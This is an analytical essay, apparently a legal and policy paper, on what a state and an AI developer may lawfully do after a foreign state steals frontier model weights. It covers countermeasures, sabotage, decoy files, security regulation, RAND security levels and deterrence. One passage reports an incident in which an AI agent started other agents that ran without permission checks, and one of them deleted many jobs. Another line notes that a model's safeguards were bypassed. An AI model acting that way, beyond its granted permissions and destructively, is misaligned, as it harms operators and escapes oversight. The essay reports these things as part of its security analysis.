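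A state can plead necessity only if the peril it faces is imminent. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary feared serious damage to its water supply and environment, but the Court found the danger too uncertain to be imminent and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The argument that the state that stole the model might one day use it for cyberattacks has the same weakness. Kurosaki likewise doubts that a hidden compromise of an AI system meets the requirement of an imminent peril.

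The plea would be stronger if the victim state learned that a group planned to publish the weights the next morning, that the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and that the host government was not responding. Deleting the file might then be the only way to prevent irreversible harm. If the victim state had ignored repeated warnings about the developer's poor security, the other state would argue that the victim state had contributed to the danger. Even if the plea succeeded, the victim state might still owe compensation to the server's owner.

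### Sabotaging the computers that run the model

If the victim state cannot find every copy, it may consider attacking the machines instead. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by corrupting its training data. They conclude that such operations would usually fall below the threshold of force, and that no rule forbids sabotage as such. An operation might still be unlawful intervention if the United States intended to dictate China's decisions or take away a choice that belongs to China.

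Corn and Jensen's conclusion gives states more freedom than many governments accept. They test sabotage against the rules on force and intervention, and do not treat sovereignty as a separate rule that sabotage might breach. A state that shares that view of sovereignty, as Britain does, can follow them. A state that considers damage or loss of function a violation of sovereignty needs a legal excuse for disabling a foreign data centre, as does any state that agrees with the African Union. Overheating the chips until they fail might also count as force, as Stuxnet arguably did, and countermeasures may not involve force.

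Proportionality is also a problem. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, eleven chips can just hold the 2-terabyte file. Suppose they are part of a cluster of 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. Destroying the cluster would do $300 million of damage in order to disable $330,000 worth of chips, and the acting state could load a backup onto another eleven the same day. If hospitals or banks also used the cluster, the damage to them would make the victim state's response harder to justify as proportionate.

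A subtler operation might alter the stolen copy to make its answers less reliable. This would take few resources and would in principle be reversible, since the developer could supply the correct weights. But if the state that stole the weights doesn't know about the alteration, the operation gives it no reason to comply with its legal obligations, and so could hardly count as a countermeasure. It might also hurt people who relied on the answers without knowing where the model came from.

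The victim state cannot prepare its response by hiding destructive software in the acting state's networks before any theft. According to Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*, Austria says the law of state responsibility cannot justify placing such "logic bombs" in advance, because no wrongful act has happened yet. For states that do not consider an intrusion without effects a breach, placing the software may need no justification, but setting it off would.

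### Help from allies

Without claiming any right to take countermeasures, allies can expel diplomats, share intelligence, refuse to sell chips and impose their own sanctions where no treaty prevents it. Kurosaki points out that each ally then acts under its own domestic law, and that a dozen sets of sanctions do not amount to a joint finding that the acting state broke international law.

States disagree on whether allies may also suspend their obligations to the acting state. Estonia argued in 2019 that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the injured state when diplomacy is not enough and the law does not permit force. France rejected the idea, and Canada found too little state practice and *opinio juris* to support it. CCDCOE concludes that Estonia was proposing a change in the law. The Articles do not settle the question, because Article 54 says only that other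 states may take "lawful measures".

Several governments have since accepted a narrower version. Austria, Denmark, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland allow collective countermeasures against a breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, according to Just Security, and New Zealand is open to the idea. Austria gives aggression and genocide as examples of such breaches. If stealing model weights breaches sovereignty, it breaches an obligation owed only to the victim state, so the narrower version would not help that state.

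Governments are more cautious in their statements than in their actions. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western states froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, though Russia had not invaded them. The freeze has limited value as a precedent because those states seldom described it as a countermeasure and because it responded to aggression rather than theft.

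The dispute matters most when the weights were in a data centre abroad. The acting state then violated the host state's sovereignty, if it violated any state's. The victim state bears the loss, but would need Estonia's rule to suspend its own obligations in response. Its better option is to persuade the host state to take the countermeasure, and to give that state evidence and technical help. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records disagreement among its experts about how far such help may go, and a state that knowingly assists an unlawful operation can itself become responsible.

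### What the developer may do

International law gives only states the right to take countermeasures, so it does not entitle the developer to break into the acting state's servers and delete the stolen weights. Doing so would probably be a crime under the law of both countries. A US bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let companies enter an attacker's network in some circumstances, but it did not pass.

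Using the developer as a deniable substitute for its intelligence service would not help the victim state. If officials tell the developer to delete the copy, the deletion is the state's own act and must meet every condition for a countermeasure. If they only know about the plan and let it proceed, the acting state can accuse the victim state of allowing its territory to be used for harm, the same complaint the victim state might otherwise have made about the private company in the fourth variant. The acting state may not believe that the developer acted alone, and may respond as if the victim state had ordered the attack.

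The developer has much more freedom on its own systems. According to Zhou, Anthropic announced new defences against distillation in October 2026, including one that stops users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. The September advisory suggested that companies might also secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected would get bad answers and have no way of knowing. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports on a proposal in Congress for the US standards institute NIST to help companies counter distillation. None of these defences affects a stolen copy, because the acting state runs it without the developer's service.

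The developer could store a decoy file that looks like the weights but contains a flawed model. The Lieber Institute recalls that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that led to a major pipeline explosion, though others dispute that the explosion happened. A decoy that simply performs badly should cause no legal trouble, since the thief chose to take it. A decoy that damages the thief's computers is legally riskier. The developer could argue that the thief carried the software into its own network, but the developer wrote that software to do harm abroad and cannot be sure who will open the file.

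### If the victim state is wrong

A government that expels the wrong state's diplomats damages a relationship and owes an apology at most, but a countermeasure against the wrong state is itself a wrongful act. The government must stop the countermeasure and pay for the damage, and the state it accused may take countermeasures in return. According to CCDCOE, the state that took the countermeasure must prove that the conditions for it were met.

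A countermeasure is lawful only if the state it targets was responsible for the theft and the theft breached an international obligation. Suppose the victim state is 63 per cent sure that the acting state's intelligence service ordered the copying, and its lawyers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a tribunal would find a breach if that were proved. The chance that both conditions are met is about 38 per cent, so a countermeasure would probably be unlawful. The victim state could still lawfully expel diplomats and restrict chip exports, provided that no treaty prohibited those measures.

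If the accused state did not steal the weights, the harm done by the response depends on the measure. If the victim state froze $360 million for 18 months, it could release the money with $21.6 million in interest. If it stopped flights for six months, it would owe the airlines' government compensation for the lost profits. Deleting the model could do far more harm. The victim state can restore a stolen copy from the developer's original, but the developer has no original of a model that the accused state trained itself.

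## Who has to keep the weights secure

If the victim state asks for compensation, the acting state may reply that the developer guarded its weights badly. That reply is legally relevant if someone had a duty to guard them, or if the victim's carelessness reduces the compensation owed.

International law places almost no duties directly on companies. It binds states and holds individuals responsible for a few grave crimes such as genocide, but no international rule requires an AI developer to secure its servers. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) describe what companies should do but are not binding. A duty to protect the weights could therefore fall on the victim state's government, or on the developer through domestic law.

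### Whether a government must make developers guard their models

A government's duty to keep the weights secure might come from the rule against letting activities on its territory seriously harm other states. In the Trail Smelter case (1941), arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The rule is related to the due diligence duty of a state whose territory hackers work from, but here a third country would bring the claim against the victim state. For example, if the acting state used the stolen model to shut down a third country's hospitals, that country might complain that the victim state had let its developer keep a dangerous model behind weak defences.

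If a state were attacked with a stolen model, its claim that the developer's home state should have prevented the theft would probably fail. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover activities that are risky "through their physical consequences", and a stolen file does not cause harm in that way. The harm also depends on another state's decisions to steal the model and then to attack with it. The claim would be more plausible if the home state's government knew that the model could help someone make a biological weapon and that spies were already in the developer's network, yet did nothing. No court has applied the duty to prevent cross-border harm to stolen software.

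Governments wrote the duty to secure nuclear material into a treaty. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also requires each party to maintain a domestic protection regime aimed at "protecting against theft and other unlawful taking". The government makes and enforces the rules, while the companies that hold licences have the main responsibility for protecting the material. Governments apparently did not want to rely on general law for this, since they negotiated an amendment.

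A similar treaty for model weights would need a different way to detect theft. Nuclear operators can detect missing material by weighing and counting it, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original files in place. The treaty would therefore have to regulate who can access the files and how much data can leave the servers.

Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closer to an existing duty. It requires every state to take measures to "account for and secure" materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including technology on national control lists that could be used to design such weapons. Some models might be usable for this purpose, since Anthropic reserves its stronger protections for models that could significantly help with the main threats it identifies, which include such weapons. A government could then arguably bring their weights under the resolution by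 adding them to its control list. The United States listed the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025 but withdrew the rule four months later. On this reading, a government could also escape the duty by taking the weights off its list, so the resolution is a weak basis for a general obligation.

### When the victim's carelessness reduces compensation

Under Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility, reparation must take account of any "wilful or negligent action or omission" by the victim that contributed to the injury. This includes the conduct of any person or company on whose behalf the state claims, so the developer's carelessness counts even if the government did nothing wrong. Careless storage mainly affects compensation. It does not make the theft lawful, and it would hardly affect a demand for deletion, because deleting only some of the copies would leave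 the responsible state with the weights.

The Commission's commentary describes negligence as a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. Tribunals have wide discretion over how much to deduct. In Occidental v. Ecuador (2012), arbitrators relied on this principle to cut an oil company's compensation by 25 per cent because it had transferred part of its rights without the government's permission. In MTD v. Chile (2004), the investors bore half their losses because they had bought land without properly checking whether they could build on it. In the running case, the developer can prove a loss of $360 million, so the same reductions would lower its compensation to $270 million or $180 million.

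The acting state would rely heavily on what the developer knew. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in its published risk report that its protections were not designed to stop states using novel attack methods, and that no frontier developer met that standard. If the developer in the running case had published a similar statement before the theft, it could not plausibly deny knowing the risk.

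But a developer can know of a weakness without being negligent. If no developer can reliably stop a top intelligence service, failing to stop one is poor evidence of negligence. It would also be strange for a state to owe less for a theft because the developer had admitted that its security was weak. Article 39 makes no exception for deliberate wrongdoing, but a tribunal could consider that the theft was deliberate when deciding how much to reduce reparation.

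The acting state would have a better argument if the developer had ignored a specific warning. Suppose an alarm goes off on day 5, when a quarter of the file has been taken, and nobody checks the alarm until day 20. A quarter of the weights would be of little use, so a prompt response would have prevented nearly all the loss. The developer would also look careless if it had skipped an easy precaution that other developers take. The government's omissions count too, for example if its intelligence service knew the developer was a target and did not warn it.

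### Laws that bind the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" probably refers to weights the developer has not published, including those of a model it sells access to.

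SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A developer could comply with this part of the law by writing in its framework that it does not defend against foreign intelligence services and then following the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 per cent of what the developer in the running case spent on training.

The developer might not have to report the theft either. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Anthropic's proposals for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), recommend requiring developers to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. That would cover the running case, but a developer that noticed the theft on day 4 could wait until day 19, when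 95 per cent of the file would have been taken, before telling the government. The government would then have lost most of the time it had to demand that the acting state stop.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to describe protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, so developers will have to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but the act does not require a particular level of security. Developers will also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

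The European Union's AI Act imposes a more direct duty. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An American developer has to comply if it puts such a model on the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

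The act does not define "adequate". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lets each signatory name the attackers it aims to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". An earlier draft set the third of RAND's five security levels as a minimum, but the final code does not. A leading developer should expect foreign intelligence services to target it, so the code is better read as requiring its security goal to cover them. Signatories also agree to report serious breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days. The act probably does not cover a model that its developer never puts on the European market, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2.

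If a developer breaks one of these laws before a theft, the acting state can cite that as evidence of negligence under Article 39.

### What new American rules might add

Three US federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous frontier models. None is law. Blocking a model's release does not prevent its theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends, or even earlier. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and a regulator with that power might insist on better security first. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice weak defences. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that liability would not obviously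 cover a thief's deliberate misuse of a stolen copy.

*Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator verify the agreed security measures before letting a company start training, much as American aviation officials follow the design of a new aircraft from an early stage. This would protect unfinished and unreleased models, which a rival state can obtain only by theft.

Anthropic's proposals would require large developers to maintain a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", hire people to attack their defences, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. Scaling security to the consequences is sensible, but without a named standard a company and its regulator could disagree for years about how much security is enough.

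The executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Executive orders mainly direct federal agencies, so this one would not by itself oblige a company to rebuild its data centres. The Pax Silica declaration, which the United States and several partners launched in December 2025, is not a treaty and sets no standard for storing weights. But if the state hosting a data centre had joined, the victim state could cite the pledge when asking it to protect the data centre better.

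### Export controls on weights

Export controls govern where a developer may send its weights. A thief will ignore these rules, but they can still make theft harder by limiting how many countries hold a copy of the weights and how many people can access them.

The American rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, barred almost all exports to countries under an arms embargo, and capped how much computing power all other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

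The underlying legal authority survived, and the Commerce Department used it on June 12, 2026 to impose the licence requirement, by letter, that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for the more specialised model. On July 1, Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

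The exemption for employees shows a difficulty with using export controls for security. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so without the exemption some of Anthropic's engineers could have needed licences to do their jobs. Excluding these engineers would give a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit, but the company would lose skilled staff, and the service could still recruit citizens.

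Export controls also help prosecutors. If the recruited employee sends weights abroad without a required licence, she may commit an export offence, and prosecutors don't have to prove that she meant to benefit a foreign government. The judge in the Linwei Ding case threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent. But the export charge is available only if a rule or a letter to the company covers the weights.

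In October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control. The draft covers putting restricted models on servers overseas, but not offering access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. If China adopts it, a Chinese developer will need government permission to keep a restricted model in a data centre abroad, and the government could refuse if it thinks the security is poor.

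### RAND's five levels

None of these rules sets a clear standard for weights, so much of the debate relies on a scale that Nevo and colleagues published for RAND. The scale ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and each level describes the strongest kind of attack a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of protection |
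|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Strong passwords, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights, kept off staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, regular attack tests |
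| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardened hardware, strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, closely checked suppliers |

Even the most expensive of these operations would cost half of what the developer in the running case spent on training, and one at the limit of what SL4 is meant to stop would cost only 0.5 per cent. A state that badly wants the model might well make stealing it a top priority, and a developer at SL4 could then still lose its weights.

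Limits on outgoing data show why one measure is rarely enough. If the developer allows no more than 1 megabit a second to leave the servers that hold the weights, the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to copy, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. If the thief first makes the file 16 times smaller, copying it takes less than 12 days, and at 100 times smaller it takes less than two. The limit is also hard to apply to a popular service, because it allows only roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second and a leading chatbot may send its users far more. The developer therefore also has to restrict who can read the file and which programs can run near it.

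### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders can't easily test a company's alarms or see who has access to the weights. But it mainly affects whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet SL4, since it says its protections are not designed to stop state attackers.

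Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and hourly logins for privileged users. Requests to sensitive systems also fail if they come from an unapproved network, even with a valid password. According to ai.rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls but withholds caveats about six of them and does not identify which six. Withholding these details makes sense as a precaution against hackers, but outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

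These controls would make both the remote intrusion and the recruited employee's theft harder. For example, the employee would need a colleague to approve her access or share their own. But the February report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the protections are designed to stop, and it defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The recruited employee fits that definition.

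Gaps in monitoring could also leave the victim state without evidence. In one incident described in the August report, Anthropic was not logging an employee's use of AI when the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions. It thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nobody stole anything, but a spy who copied files on the same computers would have left no deletions to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover everyone who uses such computers.

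Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, which gives thieves more places to attack. It also expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than developers can improve their defences. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it would be "extremely bad if Model 2 were to be stolen", and criticises the company for still treating state attackers as beyond the scope of its protections.

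### The cost of better security

Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says these measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers constantly load weights onto new machines, try outside software and share results, and each new check interrupts that work. If 500 researchers each waited two hours for approval twice a week, they would lose up to 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to the working hours of 50 full-time employees. The loss would be smaller if they did other work while they waited.

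A model that the public uses is especially hard to isolate from the internet, because its servers have to receive questions and send answers. A model that only employees use, such as Model 2, is easier to isolate. But its value lies in speeding up research, so the developer would have to isolate much of the research too, or accept slower progress.

Developers also worry that rivals won't take the same precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate large amounts of research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

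This argument is weaker for security than for some other safety measures, because a developer that protects its weights keeps its own lead whatever its rivals do. But the benefit to everyone else depends on the rivals. If three companies have similar models and only one reaches SL4, a state can steal from one of the other two. Within one country, a legal requirement for all three to reach SL4 would remove the easier targets and much of the competitive disadvantage, but foreign developers would not have to slow down.

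### Who should pay, and whether governments should help

Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more about security and that the law should require them to. The economic case for a requirement is that a developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a state steals the model, and that the theft would cost the developer $360 million and the country another $5 billion in lost security advantage. Preventing it would be worth $36 million a year to the developer but $536 million to the country as a whole. A developer that considered only its own losses would not spend $200 million a year on security, even if that eliminated the risk.

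These invented numbers justify more spending, but they do not show who should pay for it. Making the developer pay is fair in that it chose to build the model and profits from it. It also gives the developer a reason to find cheaper protections and keep fewer copies of the weights. The argument for public money is that private companies do not normally have to defeat foreign intelligence services on their own, and that most of the benefit in this example goes to the public.

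American nuclear operators must pay for guards and defences against a defined set of threats, but a federal rule exempts them from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. A similar division for AI might make developers pay to reach SL3 and share the cost of SL4 and SL5 with the government. It would be harder to apply, because an air force can defend a power station without running it, whereas stopping a covert intrusion requires constant work inside the developer's network.

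Some government help would be useful to the companies no matter who pays for security. Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which they can't simply buy. According to Constantin, the head of Strider, an intelligence company, told the Financial Times that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Hiring former intelligence officers gives a company their experience, but not the government's current information about who is attacking the company. A warning that names an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has approached could be more useful than an expensive new security system.

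Government help has drawbacks. Officials who guard the weights may gain access to the model and influence over whom the company hires. If the victim state's intelligence service protects the model as a national asset, the state that stole the weights can also more easily claim it did so for national security, a purpose that the 2015 promises against commercial theft do not cover. A developer can weaken that claim by keeping records of the model's commercial value and of its spending on security, which would also help it answer a charge of negligence.

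## Whether law and retaliation deter theft

Better security makes the weights harder to steal, while deterrence is meant to stop a state from trying by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. The state's expected gain is the value of the weights times the chance of getting them. Its expected loss is the cost of the operation, plus the harm from punishment times the chance that the victim state finds out, blames it and responds.

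### The acting state's calculation

Suppose a copy of the weights is worth $1 billion to the acting state, half of what the developer spent on training. The operation costs $10 million and has a 60 per cent chance of success. The victim state has a 50 per cent chance of discovering it, then a 60 per cent chance of being confident enough to blame the acting state, and then a 50 per cent chance of responding with measures that cost the acting state $500 million. The chance that all three happen is only 15 per cent.

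With these invented numbers, the acting state expects to gain $600 million from the theft, spend $10 million on the operation and lose $75 million to punishment, for an average net gain of $515 million. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| None | $515 million |
| Punishment costs $1 billion, not $500 million | $440 million |
| Punishment is certain, not 15 per cent likely | $90 million |
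| The chance of success is 30 per cent, not 60 | $215 million |
| The copy is worth $100 million, not $1 billion | A loss of $25 million |

Whether the threat deters theft depends most on how much the thief values the copy, which is also the figure the victim state knows least about. The same threat deters only states that value the weights at less than about $142 million. A country with few chips might value them at less than that, but one that could make full use of the model probably would not.

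The victim's side can do more to deter theft by reducing its chance of success than by increasing the punishment. Halving the chance of success lowers the expected value of the theft to the acting state by $300 million, four times as much as doubling the punishment does. Defeating a developer at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, might take an operation costing more than $1 billion, which would not be worthwhile even if it went unpunished. To deter the theft by punishment alone, with a 15 per cent chance of punishment, the victim state would have to threaten measures costing the acting state about $3.9 billion. International law affects only the punishment side of the calculation, by widening the choice of responses and perhaps bringing in allies.

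Retaliation can deter a state from theft only if the state would avoid the punishment by not stealing. A victim state that already refuses to sell the other state advanced chips can't threaten to stop selling them. The people who decide on the theft may also not be the ones punished, since an intelligence service gets the credit for a stolen model while exporters lose money from the sanctions.

### What happened after the 2015 promise

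The main real-world test of deterrence is the promise that the United States and China made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets online to help companies. The best data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a review by the American security company FireEye of 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks.

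FireEye saw active intrusions fall from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but found only 13 breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after China's promise. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

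But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have caused most of it. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and it thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that some Obama administration officials credited the decline to a combination of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy. The dates fit this explanation better. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it signaled that it was preparing sanctions. Obama said publicly that the sanctions would show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

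The timing is also consistent with American pressure having played little part. Xi was reorganising the army, putting its hackers under central command, and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer who stole designs on the side for a friendly company would have had reason to stop, whatever Washington did. FireEye gave weight to the reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, and called the promise only "one point amongst dramatic changes". Its data don't show how much each of these mattered. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect, since FireEye counted only the activity it could see on networks it had access to.

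After the lull, the security company CrowdStrike saw Chinese hackers returning in 2017 and "back in full force" throughout 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) collected similar findings that November. The attorney general had said that month that China had obviously not kept its commitment, and a senior NSA official had described a resurgence of hacking over the previous year. Chinese hackers who were apparently state-sponsored had attacked industries including artificial intelligence.

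The trade office was defending tariffs on China at the time, so it had a reason to make the strongest case it could. One of its main examples, an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers over the theft of jet engine technology, concerned hacking that ended in May 2015, before the promise. The security companies' observations are better evidence that the thefts resumed, though they don't show that every theft was commercial and so broke the promise. FireEye noted that hackers often took material with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation technology.

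The tariffs were a test of heavy punishment. By late September 2018 the United States had imposed them on about $250 billion of Chinese imports, and hacking was one of its four complaints. China retaliated, and two months later USTR found that the theft was becoming more frequent. This is weak evidence that punishment never works, because two months is a short time and China could not have ended the tariffs just by stopping the hacking. It does suggest that a penalty for stealing weights should be tied to that theft alone, so that the other government knows what would end the penalty.

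Even a temporary lull in theft might be worth having for AI, because a frontier model may lose most of its value within two years. A lull of that length does little for the maker of an engine that will stay in production for decades.

### Indictments and sanctions

Charges against state hackers have become routine. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of the practice, counted at least 23 sets of American charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, including some cases about influence operations. Very few of the accused have stood trial.

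The evidence on whether charges work is mixed. In 2020 the CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said that the infrastructure of three Chinese groups had vanished once the United States charged their members, according to CyberScoop's *Accused Chinese hackers abandon techniques after U.S. indictments*. But he said that other Chinese groups had mostly stayed active, that some of the accused might have moved to unidentified units, and that Russian and Iranian hackers tended to ignore charges. He also thought that China's Ministry of State Security had replaced the army in much of the country's intellectual property theft. On this account, an indictment forces a group to start again with new tools but doesn't stop the state from stealing.

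Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, judged the indictments by whether they stopped the theft, and concluded that they had failed. Williams repeated that verdict after the next round of charges, writing in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* that the policy had the marks of "a spectacular failure". Goldsmith argues in WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* that the charges do China very little harm compared with the billions of dollars' worth of secrets it takes, and may even signal weakness because so few cases reach a court. Supporters reply that Xi made the 2015 promise a year after the first charges. That is a fair point about the first indictment, which was a shock, but later ones have been easier for China to predict and so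 easier to accept.

Punishment also tends to come late. The contractor group whose internet domains the United States seized in August 2026 had been operating since May 2018, according to Lee, and had broken into Energy Department laboratories in 2024. Any model it had stolen in 2018 would have been worthless by the time of the seizure.

Sanctions have a similar record. In September 2025 RUSI, a London defence research institute, brought together officials and researchers from Britain, the United States and the European Union to assess them. According to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*, the group concluded that sanctions won't stop state-backed attacks but can make them slower, riskier and more expensive. In the calculation above, sanctions would raise the operation's $10 million cost and perhaps lower its chance of success. Even if they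 tripled the cost, the attacking state would still expect to gain $495 million.

Governments also use these powers sparingly. Congress passed a law in 2022 authorizing sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets, but the government did not use it until February 2026, against a Russian dealer in hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. A thief who looked at that record would probably put the chance of punishment well below 15 per cent.

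None of this proves that deterrence has failed, because nobody can count the thefts that governments considered and decided against. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* says it is unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced attacks on critical infrastructure, for which the threatened punishments are much heavier than for theft.

### Whether a clearer rule would help

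Governments could try to strengthen deterrence by agreeing that stealing model weights is unlawful. But *Holding cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh et al., 2026) found that no state had explicitly tied a public accusation of hacking to a breach of international law. Governments assess the law in private but keep quiet about it because the rules are unsettled, the evidence may be too weak, the accused state might retaliate, and some governments want to stay free to hack.

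A clear rule would let the victim state take countermeasures with less risk of acting unlawfully. It would also give allies a common basis for condemning the theft. A common basis could matter most in the European Union, where, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*, each member decides for itself whom to blame and the resulting sanctions reflect political compromise.

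If the rule raised the chance of a response from 50 to 70 per cent once the victim had blamed the acting state, and allied measures raised that state's losses from $500 million to $1 billion, the expected punishment would rise from $75 million to $210 million. A state that valued the copy at $1 billion would still gain a net $380 million from the theft. But a state would have to value the copy at more than about $367 million, up from about $142 million, for the theft to be worthwhile, so the rule would deter some states with a moderate interest in the model.

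A rule against theft would also bind the states that adopt it. In the earlier example, a theft had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the developer and its country $5.36 billion. If a rule cut that chance to 8 per cent, it would be worth about $107 million a year to them. A government would lose by adopting the rule if it had to give up foreign intelligence worth more than that. The United States very probably would lose if the rule covered every intrusion into a foreign network. It would give up much less under a rule limited to model weights, because American developers are ahead and the country has less to gain from stealing models. States that are behind have more to gain from stealing them and would be reluctant to agree.

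A rule that nobody enforces could also leave the victim worse off. If several governments declared such theft unlawful and then did nothing about the next one, other states would learn that they could ignore the declaration. Courts and the Security Council are unlikely to enforce the rule either. Hakmeh et al. note that no international court has yet heard a dispute between states over hacking and that the Council has never adopted a resolution specifically about hacking. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea that described the country's hacking in detail.

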